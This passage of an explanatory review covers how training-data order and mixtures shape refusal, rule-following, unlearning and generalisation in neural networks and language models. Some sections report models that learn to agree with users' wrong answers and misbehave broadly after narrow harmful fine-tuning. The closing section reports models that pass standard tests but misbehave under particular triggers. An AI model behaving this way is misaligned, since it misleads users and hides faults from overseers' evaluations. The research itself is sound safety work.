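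Even in the networks with separate pathways, refusal only suppresses the copying skill. Both kinds of network had learned both tasks, and Bruijns and colleagues did not measure how quickly further training could restore the refused one. Filtering the data, by contrast, prevents the model from learning the skill.

### Sentences that break rules

A second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues is a better test of order because it equalises total exposure. They trained four-layer transformers on short descriptions of people in an artificial language. Some sentences had to follow rules, for example that anyone named Alice must be a builder. A sentence that called Alice a doctor was grammatical but broke this rule.

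The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% in the imbalanced schedule, averaging 40%, and stayed at 40% in the balanced schedule. After 800 epochs, all the networks were fine-tuned for another 200 epochs without any rule-breaking sentences.

The researchers then tested the networks in two ways. When the networks generated 500 sentences freely, both kinds almost never broke a rule. In the second test, the researchers used prompts that triggered a particular rule, such as a sentence about Alice that stopped just before her job, and measured how much probability the network assigned to answers that broke the rule. That probability was clearly lower after the imbalanced schedule.

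The difference may not have shown up in free writing because many sentences don't trigger any rule. A network can appear to follow the rules by writing about people to whom they don't apply.

They also tried the imbalanced schedule in reverse, with rule-breaking sentences falling from 80% to 5%. At the end of pretraining, these networks broke fewer rules than those with the rising schedule, as expected, since they had just trained on mostly rule-following sentences. After fine-tuning, however, the falling-schedule networks did as badly as networks trained on 80% rule-breaking sentences throughout, while the rising-schedule networks did as well as those trained on only 5%.

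This is the experiment's best evidence for an effect of order. The rising and falling schedules have the same overall mix, and recency would favour the falling one. But the difference may be only in speed, since longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap.

The effect seems to depend on the first layer. To answer a prompt about Alice, the network has to use her name when it predicts her job. Networks trained on the rising schedule relied more on first-layer attention for this, and blocking that attention increased their rule-breaking more. The first layer's attention weights also settled earliest in training, so early sentences may have affected them especially strongly.

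The imbalanced schedule still helped when the researchers increased the number of rules from 5 to 40, and in networks with one, four and eight layers. However, the networks in the main experiments had fewer than a million weights, and each experiment covered only one narrow kind of data.

### Order and removal in larger models

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied a similar question in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first for one copy, second for another, third for another and last for the fourth. They then tried to remove the refusals from every copy in the same way.

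One of their methods was gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update so that the loss on the unwanted examples rises. This can enlarge a small difference left by training order. In the earlier one-weight example with a penalty of strength 0.5, starting with A led to w = 2.33 and starting with B led to w = 1.67. Suppose a developer removes A by gradient ascent on its loss, (w − 1)², with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies w's distance from 1 by 1.2, so the gap between the two runs grows by the same factor. After ten steps, the gap has gone from 0.67 to about 4.1. Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with more weights than necessary.

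In the language models, order affected how quickly the refusals disappeared and how much other skills got worse. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K varied by more than 20% between orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and removal method, the refusals decreased least when the model had learned them last.

Order also affected how thoroughly the model forgot. In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, and the researchers removed one of them. Only that wording became less likely after four of the six training orders, while both became less likely after the other two. All of these results apply to methods that use only the data to be forgotten. A method that also trains on the data to be kept might reduce the differences.

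Order can also determine how much of a behaviour remains after training that isn't meant to remove it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a model with 1 billion weights on 500 million tokens of web text and 500 million tokens of text about safety. They trained one version on the web text first and the other on the safety text first. They then fine-tuned both versions in the same way to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they gave both the same training on pairs of answers, to favour the one that AI feedback had preferred. This last stage made both versions refuse less often. The table shows the drop in refusals, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests.

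| Test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

The two versions used the same text in the same amounts, so the comparison isolates the effect of order. In the main experiments, models that ended pretraining on safety text behaved almost identically to those that ended on web text after the first round of fine-tuning, and the difference appeared only later. The difference shrank to almost nothing when the final block of text made up about 0.01% of pretraining. The safety text also made the model refuse harmless requests more often, so the model had not simply become better at recognising harm.

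Earlier exposure worked better in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), in which Feng, Ghosal and colleagues divided a fixed amount of music text between pretraining and a later specialised stage. Moving some of the text into pretraining made the model worse at predicting music text immediately after the specialised stage, but the model retained more of what it had learned about music after further training on chemistry. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Feng and colleagues mixed the early text into pretraining, whereas Lu and colleagues presented their early text as one block, followed by an equally large block of web text.

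In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on refusals and rewritten versions of harmful text, starting at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. When this material was introduced earlier, a probe of the models' internals separated safe from unsafe text more cleanly, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Models that received it later often resisted harmful requests better. But an earlier start also meant training on more of the safety material, so timing was not the only difference.

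The proportions of the training data, regardless of order, can also make a behaviour easier to suppress. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of toxic posts from the forum 4chan. More toxic text made the models more toxic before any intervention, but also made toxicity easier to detect in their internal activity. Up to a point, it also let the researchers reduce toxicity more effectively by altering that activity, with less damage to other abilities. As with the constant-mixture control in the copying experiment, this result did not require a schedule.

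It isn't clear whether schedules create separate pathways in large language models. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) reports that the input data and the architecture largely determined, before learning began, how parts of the network divided tasks early in language-model training. Changing the order of the data might therefore have less effect on this division.

### Selective generalisation

A developer can also try to limit the damage during fine-tuning. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues studied selective generalisation, which means training a model so that the intended skill generalises broadly but unwanted behaviour does not. They compared seven methods, each using a small set of examples of good behaviour.

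In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give bad medical advice, a deliberately harmful stand-in for a narrow skill. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Mixing in about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers did not prevent this. Giving those examples much more weight did, but the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

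A simple penalty worked better than the more elaborate methods. It penalises any change from the original model's output probabilities on the good examples. Even with this penalty, the researchers found a trade-off between learning the narrow behaviour and preserving the rest of the model's behaviour.

The subject of the added examples also mattered. In another experiment, a small model learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. The answers in the training data were always correct, but the model also began agreeing with wrong ones. Adding examples of rejecting wrong answers about capital cities did not stop this. Only examples about the same kind of arithmetic did.

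In the copying experiment, Bruijns and colleagues also mixed in examples of the behaviour they wanted the networks to keep. With the same fine-tuning data, the balanced networks still overrefused at first, while the imbalanced networks hardly did. Earlier training can therefore affect how well mixing works. But the copying problem was much easier than the one Azarbal and colleagues studied, because the added sequences covered the whole task that the networks were meant to keep. Azarbal and colleagues deliberately used examples that covered only some of the situations in which the model might misbehave.

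*Conditional misalignment* (2026) later reported that mixing harmless data into harmful training data, or fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, can also produce a model that passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. The artificial-language experiment found a similar gap between free writing and targeted prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes avoiding such hidden triggers by training with an added component that the developer removes before releasing the model.
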